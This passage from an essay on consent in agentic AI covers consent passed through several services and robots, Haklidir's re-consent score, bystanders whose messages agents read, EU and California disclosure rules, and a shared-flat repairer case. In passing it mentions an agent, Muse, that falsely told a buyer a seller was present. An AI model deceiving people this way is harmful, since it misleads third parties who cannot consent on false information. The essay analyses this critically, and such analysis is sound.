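Rida's levels measure how much the agent does for its user, which is a poor guide to how many other people it affects. An agent that only summarises a group chat is at the lowest level, yet it reads what everyone in the group has written. An agent that plans and pays for a solo train journey is at the highest level but may affect nobody else. Designers therefore also need to check whose home, body or information each step involves.

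### When consent passes through several hands

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 30 experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. Existing systems usually treat consent as a person agreeing once to one action by one service, but an agent may try several services before one works. In the paper's example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant and the booking fails, so the agent books elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

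Withdrawing consent raises a similar problem. If the user changes their mind, another agent may carry on as if the permission still held, and companies that received the user's data may already have stored it. Cancelling an agent's access only stops that agent from doing more. Suppose an agent has sent a door code to a cleaning company, which has passed it to a cleaner. The resident has to tell both of them that the visit is off and then change the code. She can tell them only if the agent kept a list of everyone who received the code.

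Some recipients of a person's data may be unable to undo what they have done with it, even if the person withdraws consent. Pistilli and Trevelin note that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing the data's influence is very difficult.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring proof of identity for very sensitive decisions and otherwise asking for consent only when the agent departs from its expected course. They do not think agents should ask about everything, because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading. It is still unclear how large a departure should trigger a question. These are expert judgments from a workshop, with no measurements of how often consent fails in this way.

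*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) applies the idea to robots. In one scenario, a resident tells a home system to "keep the house tidy". The system sends a kitchen robot, which arranges for a delivery robot to take away expired items. Each robot's interpretation is reasonable, but few people would think that "tidy" allowed a machine to throw away their belongings.

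Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when to ask again:

Γ = α × IR + β × t + γ × D + λ × A

IR is how irreversible the act is, t is the time since the person consented, D is the number of handovers, and A is the ambiguity of what the person agreed to. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the four weights add up to 1. In Haklidir's example, a patient has agreed to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give an oral medicine. He rates irreversibility at 0.6 and gives it a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.24. The other three each have a weight of 0.2, with time contributing 0.075, the handovers 0.12 and ambiguity 0.06.

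Giving the medicine scores a total of 0.495, which is above Haklidir's threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking. If the threshold were 0.5, the robot would also give the medicine without asking. Haklidir says that the weights and threshold still need to be tested. His two fixed rules are more useful for now. A robot may not pass on a permission unless the person allowed it, and an irreversible act always needs new consent.

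### People who delegated nothing

Even a perfect record of the principal's wishes does not cover the other people an agent's actions affect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action and get a remedy, and it was about AI in general. The sample was not representative and one person did most of the classification, so the figures do not show how many companies have such a procedure. They suggest that people who write about agents describe effects on bystanders more often than they explain what bystanders can do about them.

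The keyboard buyer had agreed to come to the building and meet a seller. He chose to wait another eleven minutes after Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. Because his choice rested on false information, he did not validly consent to waiting for someone who did not know he was coming. Robb could not have fixed this by giving Muse broader permission, because only the buyer could consent to how he spent his evening.

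**Friends whose messages an agent reads** may not know it exists. Gurman reports in *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns* that when OpenAI released the Apple Messages plugin, it stressed that the feature requires the user's consent. The other people in the conversations do not have to agree. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about chat agents that imitate a particular person, notes that these people receive no notice and cannot opt out. Its lead author built such an agent from personal messages, some from friends who had since died and could not be asked.

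*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the security expert Paul Walsh compared ChatGPT's text-search plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the comparison was a little too strong because the user has to switch the feature on. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request calls for them, and does not automatically upload or index the whole history.

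People have always been able to show their letters to others, and an agent would be useless if it needed every correspondent's consent before searching its user's messages for the date of a dinner. But a friend who confides in someone does not expect software to search years of confidences for an unrelated errand. A sensible compromise would let the agent look up the date but forbid it to repeat a friend's secrets to others or keep them for later tasks.

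In a group chat, a single act of consent may not be enough. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personalised agent that one person introduced into an existing group, and argues that agreeing to Liv's presence is different from agreeing to what she does with the conversation. One member tested whether she would leak gossip. OpenAI set a clearer limit for ChatGPT, which does not use personal memory or create new memories in group chats.

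A remote operator may see visitors to a home through a robot such as NEO without ever meeting them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the person an agent acts for cannot consent on behalf of family members or visitors whom the agent perceives. An owner's permission for an operator to see into the living room does not establish that a guest has agreed to be watched.

NEO's lights change colour during remote operation, but a guest won't understand the signal unless they know what the colours mean. The owner should tell people about the session before it starts and let them leave the room or ask for a later time. Even then, a cleaner who needs the job may not feel free to object. The law offers limited help. Haklidir notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes manufacturers assess the dangers of people and robots sharing a space. The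 regulation does not require a robot to check that the people around it have consented to what it is doing.

### Rules on disclosing an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider is the company that supplies the agent, so a private seller does not have to write the notice.

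California has had a narrower law since 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. The law requires intent and defines a bot as an account whose activity is wholly or almost wholly automated, so an agent that sends a few messages from a person's ordinary account may not count as a bot.

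Neither law applies to a keyboard sale in Toronto, and Muse's message would still have been false with a notice attached. The buyer needed to know that software had written the message and that Robb had not confirmed he was at home.

The European duty also depends on whether the person interacted with the agent. The buyer exchanged messages with an agent, so in Europe he would have a good claim to be told that he was dealing with one. If an agent silently searches a friend's old messages, she has not interacted with it, so the duty does not cover her. A guest in front of a remotely operated robot has the reverse problem, since he may think he is alone with a machine when a person is watching.

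### A repairer at a shared flat

Suppose Priya and Tom rent a flat together and have separate bedrooms. Priya's agent, which can open the front door, has booked a repairer for the washing machine on Tuesday at ten. Priya approved the company, the time and a maximum price of €120. When the repairer rings the bell, she is on a plane, and Tom is asleep after working all night, with his phone on silent. Should the agent let the repairer in?

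The agent has Priya's authority. Flatmates also commonly let in guests and repairers without asking each other every time, although the lease and local law may say more. But they usually assume that whoever invited the visitor will be there to keep an eye on him. Here a stranger would be alone in the flat with someone who is asleep. Tom's acceptance of Priya having a friend over does not extend to this, and Priya cannot consent to it for him.

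Apeiron and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that one person controls each resource, so their model would need to be extended to cover a shared kitchen. Different parts of the visit need permission from different people.

| Act | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Letting the repairer into the kitchen unaccompanied | Priya and Tom |
| Letting him into Tom's bedroom | Tom |
| Telling him that Tom is at home asleep | Tom |
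| Paying for the repair | Priya, or both if they share the cost |
| Filming him with a camera in the kitchen | Priya, Tom and the repairer |

Tom's consent can cover a time when he is asleep, as long as he gave it beforehand. On Monday evening the agent could have asked him: "A repairer is coming to the kitchen at ten tomorrow. Priya will be away. May I let him in if you are asleep?" A yes would still hold in the morning, like the parent's permission to use the car. If Tom did not reply, that would not count as a yes.

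Tom should also be able to change his mind after consenting. If he texts Priya at nine to say he would rather be awake for the visit, her phone will be in flight mode and she won't see the message until she lands. He needs a way to tell the agent directly, and the agent then has to tell the repair company.

The repairer also has to decide whether to take the job. He may not want to work in a home where nobody expects him and a sleeping tenant might wake up and mistake him for a burglar. The agent should tell him beforehand that Priya won't be there. If Tom has agreed to share it, the agent should also say that another tenant may be in.

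Haklidir's score shows how a system could miss all this. He gives opening a door as an example of a fully reversible act. In his medicine example, time reaches its maximum of 1 after eight hours, and Priya approved the visit the evening before at the latest. Using his weights, with 0.1 for irreversibility, 1 for time, 0.2 for one handover and 0.1 for ambiguity, the score is

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3

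That is still well below 0.45, so the agent would open the door. The door is easy to close again, but the score does not include what could happen while the repairer is inside, or whether everyone affected consented.

If nobody asked Tom, the agent should ring him. If he doesn't answer, it should apologise to the repairer and rebook, since the laundry can wait. Priya should pay any call-out fee, because it was her errand and her agent could have asked Tom the night before.

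If a burst pipe is pouring water through the ceiling of the flat below, the agent should act without waiting for Tom to wake. It should close the water valve if it can, ring Tom repeatedly and call a plumber. If Tom still doesn't wake, it may let the plumber in. The emergency justifies the entry, and the agent should not record it as Tom's consent. It should restrict the plumber to the leak, keep trying to wake Tom, and leave him a message saying who came in, when and why.
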